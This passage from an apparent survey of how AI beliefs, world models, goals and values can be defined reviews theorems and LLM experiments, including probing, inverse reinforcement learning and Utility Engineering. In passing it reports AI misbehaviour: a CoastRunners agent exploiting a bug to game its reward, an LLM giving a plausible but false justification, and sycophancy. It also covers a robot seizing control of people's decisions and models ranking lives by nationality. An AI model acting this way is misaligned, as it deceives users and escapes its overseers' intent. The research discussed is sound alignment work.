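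This gives only the ratio, because the program would switch at the same point if the rates were 40 and 20 per cent. To find the rates themselves, the observer has to compare a treatment with something whose value is known. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) does this by mixing in cases where the experimenter has fixed every variable, which here includes whether each treatment would work on the patient.

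With probability q, the experimenter sets Z to 1 and leaves the rest to chance. With probability 1 − q, the program gets a patient on whom B is certain to work and A is certain to fail. The program knows q but not which kind of patient it has. A now works with probability aq and B with probability 1 − q, so the program switches between A and B where aq = 1 − q. That happens at q = 0.56 if a is 0.8, and at q = 0.71 if a is 0.4. To find b, the experimenter sets Z to 0 instead and mixes in patients on whom only A works.

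### From one cure rate to a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can repeat this method until it yields a whole causal model, meaning a graph of which variables directly affect which others, with the probabilities involved. They make four main assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables there are.
- The agent's decision doesn't change any variable in the environment that affects the utility. A prescription doesn't change which form of the illness a patient has, or whether they are someone the drug would cure.
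- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
- The agent does well under every "local intervention" and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or flipping it, or hides one of the agent's observations. The experimenter tells the agent which intervention is in force.

If the agent always chooses the best policy, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret (the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy) is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model. For small δ, the worst-case error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions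 depend on exact coincidences. For example, one variable might change how widely another varies but not its average, when only the average affects which choice is best.

This kind of competence requires a model of causes, not just correlations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. Suppose it was a drug that lowers fever. On the old ward, a normal temperature was a sign of mild illness, but on the new one it may show only that the drug has worked. To adjust without trial and error, the doctor must know that the illness causes the fever and not the other way round.

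The assumption about decisions rules out the delivery drone, since its moves change its location. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to extend to such cases, because the assumption is mainly there to simplify the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, proves the result "even under mediation", which would cover agents whose decisions change the environment.

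### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that act over many steps. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

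Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who sees only how the agent acts for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method relies on either-or goals. For example, the mouse on ice moves right three quarters of the time when it tries to. An observer could ask it to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts, succeeding more than k times or succeeding at most k times. A good agent chooses the first goal for values of k up to 74 and the second from 75 onwards, so the observer can infer how slippery the ice is from the value of k at which the mouse switches.

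For fixed δ, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the mouse is half as successful as the best possible agent at goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error in the 75 per cent figure is at most 8.7 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.87 points. So even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are harder to recover. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for the same mouse with 101 sub-goals is 0.0063, more than six times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be fairly good at long tasks without having learned how often a rare accident happens, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extract its model for a safety check.

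Richens and colleagues prove, however, that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if it cares only about the next state.

They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained an agent on records of random movement, and longer records let it handle longer goals. At every length the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for this agent. Yet the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√n.

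The two theorems recover different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a drone's camera can see a windsock. To pursue many goals in an unchanged world, the drone only needs to know that the windsock's position is correlated with the wind. To also cope when somebody ties the windsock down, it must know that the wind moves the windsock. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

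Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, which few real agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to prove a version without that assumption.

### A model in the policy may not be in the machine

Neither theorem shows that a model exists inside the agent as a separate, usable thing, although the titles of these papers suggest that agents "learn" or "contain" world-models. The hospital program could look up the best prescription for every intervention in a table, just as a drone could maximise utility by looking up its moves in a table without scores. Both cure rates could be worked out from the hospital program's table, even though neither is written in it. Richens and colleagues state that their result concerns a model encoded in the policy. They make no claim about whether the agent plans with that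 model, or about what the agent knows.

A complete table of this kind would be impossibly large for a realistic task, so a machine that passed these tests would probably have to compute its answers from something more compact. This limit on storage is a good reason to suspect an internal model, but it doesn't show what form the model takes or where to find it.

The behavioural definition also has trouble with false beliefs. The theorems assume that the agent is competent, so they recover the real environment, to within the error bound. The drone that mistakes a highway for a delivery address doesn't meet this assumption, so the theorems don't cover it. Richens and colleagues mention a variant that handles this case. If the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own world-model*, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes, with the same error bound. However,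 this variant presupposes that the agent has a world-model.

Inferring beliefs from mistakes also requires knowing the goal. Suppose the hospital program switches treatments at α = 1/2 instead of 1/3. It may falsely believe that the two treatments have equal cure rates. Or it may have the right rates but value a cure by B twice as much as a cure by A, perhaps because B has milder side effects. Its choices between A and B fit both explanations. The difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour alone belongs under the definition of goals.

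### Looking for beliefs inside language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. To learn whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, an experimenter can offer a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which bet they take. A language model can't receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would want one. Herrmann and Levinstein added that these models do no long-term planning, which is no longer a good argument. According to Levine, by May 2026 AI systems could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. Researchers now have plenty of behaviour to study, but they are still uncertain what the models want.

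Researchers have full access to a language model's internal activity, which they have never had with a person. So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false and use that mark to work out what to write. Some sceptics say this is hopeless because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system makes its predictions. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people keep track of the truth about many things because it helps.

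They propose four standards, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* What researchers decode should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence.* The decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result. The decoding should also work for compound sentences.
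- *Uniformity.* One decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Earlier experiments show why accuracy alone is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity. The probes did very well, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found a property that correlated with truth in the original data.

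Adding negations fixes only one such gap. Researchers can score accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" largely coincides with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most scientists". They can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a coherent probe should label exactly one of those claims true. But "most Westerners believe it" can be about as coherent as "it is true", so a probe trained only for coherence may detect what most Westerners believe instead of what is true.

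There is also weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because researchers can't use a representation they can't find for a new sentence, even if the model uses it. Better methods could therefore reveal a uniform representation where simple probes don't.

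To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers alter it and watch what the model does. For example, they might shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model then advises someone to use a newspaper instead of an umbrella in the rain, it was probably using that representation. The test is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for advising them honestly, and researchers don't know what else determines the output.

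Two experiments show the difference this standard makes. In one that Richens and Everitt discuss, researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its activity. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. The representation therefore passes a test of whether the model uses it. The map that probes read from GPT-OSS-20B in the maze experiment hasn't passed such a test, because altering a single layer didn't change the model's moves.

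Richens and colleagues worry that tests of this kind are circular. They argue that anyone who expects a model to adjust sensibly when its representation is altered already assumes that it has a causal world-model. That would be a problem if researchers took the adjustment for granted, but they can observe whether it happens, and the maze result shows that a system can fail the test.

### From features to propositions

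If a probe detects "highway" in a drone's activity, the drone might believe it is above a highway, be considering what would happen if it were, or have a highway as its target. These are different attitudes to the same content. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of such propositional attitudes, which include belief, desire and subjective probability. People explain one another this way, and he thinks these attitudes are likely to be central to understanding AI too.

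He challenges the field to develop "thought logging", a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. For the drone, one entry might record a belief, held with 69 per cent confidence, that the ground below is a highway, and another might record a desire to land in a yard. Separate entries for beliefs and desires would also remove the ambiguity of the word *belief* in active inference.

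Chalmers assesses the current tools for this task, including probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's activity into simpler features) and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A thought log would require more from these tools than the four standards do. The standards help researchers decide whether a representation works like a belief, but a log would also have to cover desires and other attitudes, and be updated as they change.

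### What a system asserts

The written reasoning is the easiest of these to read, and safety researchers already depend on it. Levine notes that investigators of the Hugging Face attack used transcripts in which AI agents reasoned to themselves about how to carry out the hack. But he reports that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Treating a system's assertions as its beliefs requires no access to its internals, and it works for complicated statements that no probe can yet decode. However, it makes lying impossible by definition, because lying requires asserting something you don't believe. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a language model that interviews job candidates and explains its recommendations. It could reject somebody because of their race and give an unrelated justification that sounds reasonable. They also point out that training on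 human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

The following table shows whether three versions of the hospital program believe that treatment A cures 80 per cent of patients with Z = 1.

| Program | Going by its choices | Going by its internal states | Going by its assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete table of best prescriptions | Yes | No, it stores no cure rate | No, it asserts nothing |
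| A planner that stores and uses the figure of 80 per cent but often runs out of time and picks at random | Only roughly, if at all | Yes | No, it asserts nothing |
| A chatbot that tells doctors 80 per cent but calculates with 50 | No, its choices fit 50 per cent | No | Yes |

For safety work, the internal definition seems the best of the three where researchers can apply it, because it allows for false beliefs and lies. The other two are still useful as evidence. When a system's choices or assertions conflict with a probe's reading, either the system's behavior needs explaining or the probe is wrong.

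### Whether two agents' concepts can be translated

In the hospital example, the experimenter supplied the variable Z. A machine might divide up the illness differently, and an inspector who found its beliefs might then be unable to state them in human terms. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that two theories can make the same predictions with entirely different internal structures.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when translation is guaranteed to be possible. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains them with a latent variable, a quantity in its model that it doesn't observe directly. Both latents satisfy *mediation*, which means that once we know the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work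 out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

She has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Either region is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region carry no further information about those in the other.

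In the proof, Bob's latent determines anything that X₁ and X₂ each determine, because it satisfies mediation. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so Bob's latent determines it too. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

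Suppose Alice's concept were instead "the temperature, plus the position of one particular molecule in the left-hand region". It would still satisfy mediation, but if Bob tracked only the right-hand region, nobody could recover the molecule's position from his latent.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows small errors, in which Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's. They also give an example where translation works in only one direction. Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who knows the exact bias can therefore almost always predict whether a batch came up mostly heads, but knowing that it did doesn't reveal the exact bias. Similarly, an AI with finer concepts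 than ours might be able to express our concepts even if we couldn't express all of its concepts.

The theorem identifies which concepts are sure to translate, but it doesn't explain why an agent would form them. Levine mentions a second approach, Eisenstat's *condensation*, which concerns how concepts emerge from the state an agent uses to make its predictions.

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate meanings beforehand, and researchers have merged separately trained neural networks. But the theorem's guarantee holds only if the agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide what they observe into those two parts. Some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately, and the theorem doesn't ensure that "harm" or "consent" is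 one. If an AI predicts some events much better than its operators do, their predictions differ, so the guarantee doesn't cover the concepts the AI uses to predict those events.

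## Defining goals and values

An observer who knows what a system wants can infer much of what it believes from its choices. It is harder to find out what the system wants, and researchers use at least five terms for these wants.

### Reward, goal, preference, utility and value

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a drone to deliver pizzas. During training, every customer has an orange landing pad outside the door, and the training program gives the drone a point whenever a customer confirms that the pizza has arrived. After training ends, the drone's first real customer has no landing pad, but the neighbours have an orange trampoline, and the drone leaves the pizza on it.

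- *Reward* is the number that the training program gave. A pizza on the trampoline would have earned nothing, but nobody is awarding points any more.
- A *goal* is what the drone acts to bring about, which seems to be a pizza on something orange.
- A *preference* is a comparison between options. If the drone always picks the nearer of two orange objects, it prefers the nearer one.
- *Utility* is a set of numbers that represents preferences. An observer might give the nearer object 1, the further one 0.7 and bare grass 0.
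- A *value* is what somebody cares about or has reason to care about. The customer values dinner, and the neighbours value their privacy.

The drone has achieved its goal and got the highest available utility, but the delivery would have earned no reward and does not serve anyone's values.

The drone's goal differs from its reward because training adjusts the drone's network to make behaviour that earned points more likely, without specifying a goal. "Put the pizza on something orange" and "get the pizza to the customer" earned exactly the same points during training, so which goal the network acquires depends on something other than the points, such as which is easier to learn. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Levine thinks a theory that could predict a system's goals from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

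A reward can also be wrong from the start. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. It exploited a bug to get a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. The agent did what its reward encouraged, but its designers had wanted it to race. An inspector might find such a mistake by reading the reward function, but the drone's reward function looks fine, so the inspector has to study the drone itself.

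### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing a person's behaviour isn't enough to infer what they want. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the person wants and the planner p, which includes any biases and mistakes, turns R into actions. The person's policy is then p(R), and an observer can know this policy perfectly without knowing R.

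Take a woman who plays perfect chess. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and always finds the best move. But she might want to lose and always choose the worst possible move for losing. To put this in symbols, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

and the two explanations predict the same move in every position.

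Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew about two milder ambiguities. The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, which is harmless. Behaviour in one environment may also reveal only some of what a person wants, but an observer can resolve this by watching them act well in enough other environments. More observation doesn't help with the chess player, because the two explanations predict the same moves even in games she hasn't played. The causal test for agents doesn't help either. A mouse that hated cheese but always chose the worst way to avoid it would adapt to slippery ice exactly as a mouse that loved cheese would.

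Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, is the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing the signs of p and R barely lengthens the program, so "wants to lose, and is terrible at it" is about as simple as "wants to win, and is good at it".

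Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the true one. One is that the woman wants nothing and makes these moves regardless. Another is that she wants to make each move for its own sake, like the drone that circled the lamppost. Each consists of her policy plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function always produces her policy.

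A realistic explanation of a person is probably longer, since it also has to specify their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include details like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and don't claim to have proved it.

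The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. It assumes a language that can express simple operations, such as changing a sign, in a few lines. Changing the measure of complexity to penalise programs that take a long time to run doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the woman who wants nothing, but not the one who wants to lose.

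If both explanations always predict the same moves, it doesn't matter which is right for predicting the woman's chess. It does matter if an AI system learns R by watching her and then pursues R with its own, competent planner. The system would help her win under one explanation and deliberately lose her games under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that a machine with no information about R has no safe policy. For any policy it follows, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst loss any policy could incur.

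### Assumptions that break the tie

To choose between the explanations, an observer has to assume something about what people want or how good they are at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They encode a view of what counts as a mistake, and nobody can learn them from observed behaviour alone. The table lists the main candidates, with problems raised by Armstrong and Mindermann and in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

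| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | Every mistake looks like a wish, so someone who fails an exam must have wanted to fail |
| People make random mistakes, but better actions are more likely | Mistakes that people make repeatedly still look like wishes |
| People make mistakes from a list of known biases | The list may omit important biases |
| The process behind a choice shows what it was for | The observer has to know what the parts of the process represent |
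| People can usually recognise each other's mistakes | Their judgements differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions |

Researchers most often use the second assumption, which amounts to MacDermott and colleagues' prediction rule with β above zero. This stops a miswired thermostat from scoring as highly as a working one, but it requires assuming that the system is better than chance at achieving its goals.

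The fourth assumption is the most promising for machines, since developers can inspect them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house and must call or fold. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. For this hand, one reward function is exactly the negative of the other. Alice calls. This could mean that she wants the money and has concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or that she wants to lose to Bob and has concluded from his confident play that she probably will.

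Her action is the same either way, but the computation behind it differs. One version of Alice calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read the program could tell which Alice they were dealing with, provided they were sure that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The variables in a neural network aren't labelled, so finding a system's goals depends on the same tests of internal representations as finding its beliefs.

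A robot could be dangerous even if it explains a person's behavior correctly. If it has correctly inferred what someone wants, and that they pursue it badly, it can get them more of it by taking control of their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which might give the robot a reason not to take control.

### When the world-model changes

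Even a precisely stated goal can stop making sense when an agent adopts a better world-model. For example, a goal about atoms might lose its meaning when an agent switches from classical to quantum physics. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to resolve it.

De Blanc defines the goal in terms of the world and translates it when the agent's theory changes. Defining the goal entirely in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same when the theory changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

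His example is an agent that thinks its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function assigns 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the rest, but the fourth square is not the right-hand end.

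De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one, along with a second map in the other direction. Good maps pass two tests:

1. *Movement.* Take a square in the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of moving left or right, and translate the answer back. The result should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold starting from the old model.
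2. *Observation.* A square and its translation should give the same sensor readings.

He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up the mismatches, and has a program adjust both maps until it can't reduce the total any further. The program got stuck at different answers from different starting points, so he took the best of ten runs. The utility of a new square is then the average utility of the old squares it maps to:

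U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

The table shows his map and the utilities that follow from it. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand on the third of the four old squares.

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it maps to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility, if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
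| Utility, if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end, as we would expect. The other goal, the third square, is less clear. In a corridor of four squares, the third square is both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, so the designers never had to say which they meant. With five squares these are different places, and the map takes the goal to the square next to the right end. This may be what the designers wanted, but the calculation used movements and sensors and did not include their reasons for picking the third square.

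De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end, whereas a drone has no sensor for "nobody is hurt". Natural latents don't guarantee a translation here either, because when an agent changes its world-model, the new one usually predicts better than the old one.

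People go through ontological crises too, and de Blanc suggests studying how they cope. Someone who stops believing in souls doesn't usually stop caring about their friends. They seem to have had reasons for caring that survived the change of theory, whereas a table of utilities doesn't include reasons.

### Whether values are preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make reasons central to their criticism of what they call the *preferentist* approach to AI alignment. This approach models people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treats expected utility as the standard of rationality, and defines alignment as satisfying the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They think each of these ideas is mistaken, or at least too limited.

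Their deepest objection to the first idea is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often when they first face a choice. Suppose two managers both prefer to keep an elderly employee, one out of loyalty and the other for fear of a lawsuit. If the law changes so that he can no longer sue, the second manager will fire him. An AI system that had recorded only the managers' preferences couldn't have predicted this difference or given either of them good advice.

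"Loyal" is what philosophers call a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act loyal suggests that it was good and also gives some idea of what happened, which the word "good" alone barely does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to learn such concepts and treat them as inputs to people's decisions. A thick account of the first manager would include what loyalty is and why it applies here. This would provide a basis for answering questions that arise in new cases, such as whether loyalty to the employee means helping him to retire.

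They also argue that some values are incommensurable, which again conflicts with the completeness axiom. Because preferences change over time and conflict across situations, it is unclear what it would mean to align a general-purpose assistant with them. They propose aligning it with the standards of a good assistant instead, though who sets those standards is a separate dispute.

Utility functions seem able to use thick descriptions. If one outcome is "I betray an old colleague" and another is "I lose a lawsuit", the two managers have different utility functions after all. But the theorems about utility start from a given list of outcomes. Someone still has to decide which descriptions belong on the list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think valuing consists mostly of making that decision.

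In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt doubts that anyone yet has the right concept of value to define. He calls the idea of values *promissory* because people who want to build a powerful AI hope that its "values" will be whatever allows them to specify its ultimate effects. They are betting that today's rough notion, which comes mostly from human wanting, will develop into a concept that lets them do this. A precise definition now would be easier to analyse, but it might exclude the part that matters.

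Two of the essay's examples, the first of which is friendship, show how values can differ from a ranking of outcomes. A person's friendship partly consists of noticing the friend in the street, having skills that they use together, and sharing memories. These support one another, so seeing a friend who has drifted away can make the person care again. If someone deleted all of this and left only a feeling of warmth, the warmth might soon fade. No single part of the mind contains the friendship, so an engineer could not simply find it and copy it into a machine.

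The second is valuing parliamentary government. Somebody who values it wants a parliament to decide about taxes, wars and technologies that don't exist yet, but may have no view about what it should decide. Working out a ranking of possible worlds from the parliament's decisions would require waiting for it to make them or simulating its debates in full. The essay adds that such a value lasts only if it can extend to new things, because a parliament that couldn't understand a powerful new technology would lose control to people who could.

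The parliament example is a good argument against defining values as rankings of end results, but a weaker one against Levine's version of utility, which scores whole trajectories. A utility function could give 1 to every history in which a parliament made the decisions and 0 to the rest. That function is short and isn't fitted to anyone's behaviour after the fact. But it depends on what "parliament" means, which leads to an ontological crisis when half the members are AI systems and someone has to decide whether the body is still a parliament.

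### Utility as an idealisation

Most people who use utility functions treat utility as an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics, and don't claim that human values are literally numbers. They judge the idealisation by whether it helps to predict or design something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that it has been enormously successful in economics.

A utility function is also hard to replace. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy, and that it carries over better to new environments. A machine that only imitates people can't do better than they do. To improve on a human pilot's route, the drone needs a way to score routes nobody has flown. A utility function provides a formula for choosing between two flight paths, which the thick account of loyalty doesn't yet offer.

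How well a reward function can represent people's values depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning one for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. For example, people can probably agree on how many minutes of delay a quieter route is worth. But they may refuse to put a number on breaking a promise, and a program that infers a reward function from their choices will assign one anyway. Researchers who fit utility functions to language models run a similar risk.

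### Do language models have values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are coherent enough for a utility function to describe them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, to separate a preference from a habit of answering "A".

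They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for inconsistent answers, and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should pick the first about 84 per cent of the time.

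The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the fitted utilities were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how each model's utility for saving N people of a given nationality grew with N, and used this to calculate exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny valuing one country's people above another's. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

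### Whether the preferences are stable

In such an experiment, a model that has no preference between two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". This forced choice hides any gaps in the model's preferences, which matters because the fitted utility function assumes that those preferences are complete. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that Mazeika and colleagues' high-level findings did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent.

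Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's apparent opinions by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between national averages in the human data.

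Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with numerical answers. They asked language models how much a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay 12 dollars for a lamp and 5 for a mug, they should be willing to pay 7 to swap the mug for the lamp. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The result is a warning for companies that build shopping agents on such estimates, but it is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences, because the models were estimating somebody else's.

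### Whether the preferences motivate anything

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. It first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and enacting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by this measure.

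Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each one.

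| What the prompt changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6. Even prompts that offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better essays than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

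The models did better when the prompt urged them to, unlike a conscientious translator, who would work equally hard for any charity because she would already be doing her best. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. This is harder to rule out, although their work got worse when the outcome was harmful, which suggests that they didn't ignore the promises altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop in quality may be a learned response to certain topics. They also didn't test the most advanced models, which would have cost too much.

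Whether these models have values depends on which definition of value we apply to the evidence:

| If a model's values are... | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Whatever utility function predicts its forced choices | It has them, and they fit larger models better |
| Opinions that survive a change of format | It often lacks them |
| What it picks when it can answer freely | They match the fitted utilities in over 60% of cases for the largest models |
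| What it works harder to bring about | No sign of them in the models tested |
| Reasons that it applies to new kinds of case | None of these experiments tested this |

Zhou and Ackerman infer that a disturbing ranking isn't necessarily a safety concern, because it doesn't motivate the model as a desire would motivate an animal. That eases the worry that a model will scheme to save Japanese lives at the expense of American ones, but the ranking can still matter when the model's job is to choose. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks but did match the advice they gave about donations. A charity that asked such a model how to divide its budget could end up acting on the ranking, even if the model had no desire to see it carried out.

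## Frameworks that start from meaning or mind

We can ask what a language model values only if we treat it as something that can have values. In most frameworks, researchers assume from the start that there is a decision-maker with beliefs and goals, then try to work out what those are. Other researchers want to explain that assumption, so they start with what makes one mind trust another, what makes a symbol mean something, or what makes something a mind or a person.

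### Endorsement

Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, proposed a framework of this kind in December 2023. Its basic relation is *endorsement*. You endorse a process if you would adopt its conclusions as your own if you knew them. In the case of beliefs, Alice endorses Bob's opinion about X if

P_A(X | "Bob gives X probability p") = p

for every p that Bob might give. When Alice supposes that Bob's probability is p, hers becomes p too.

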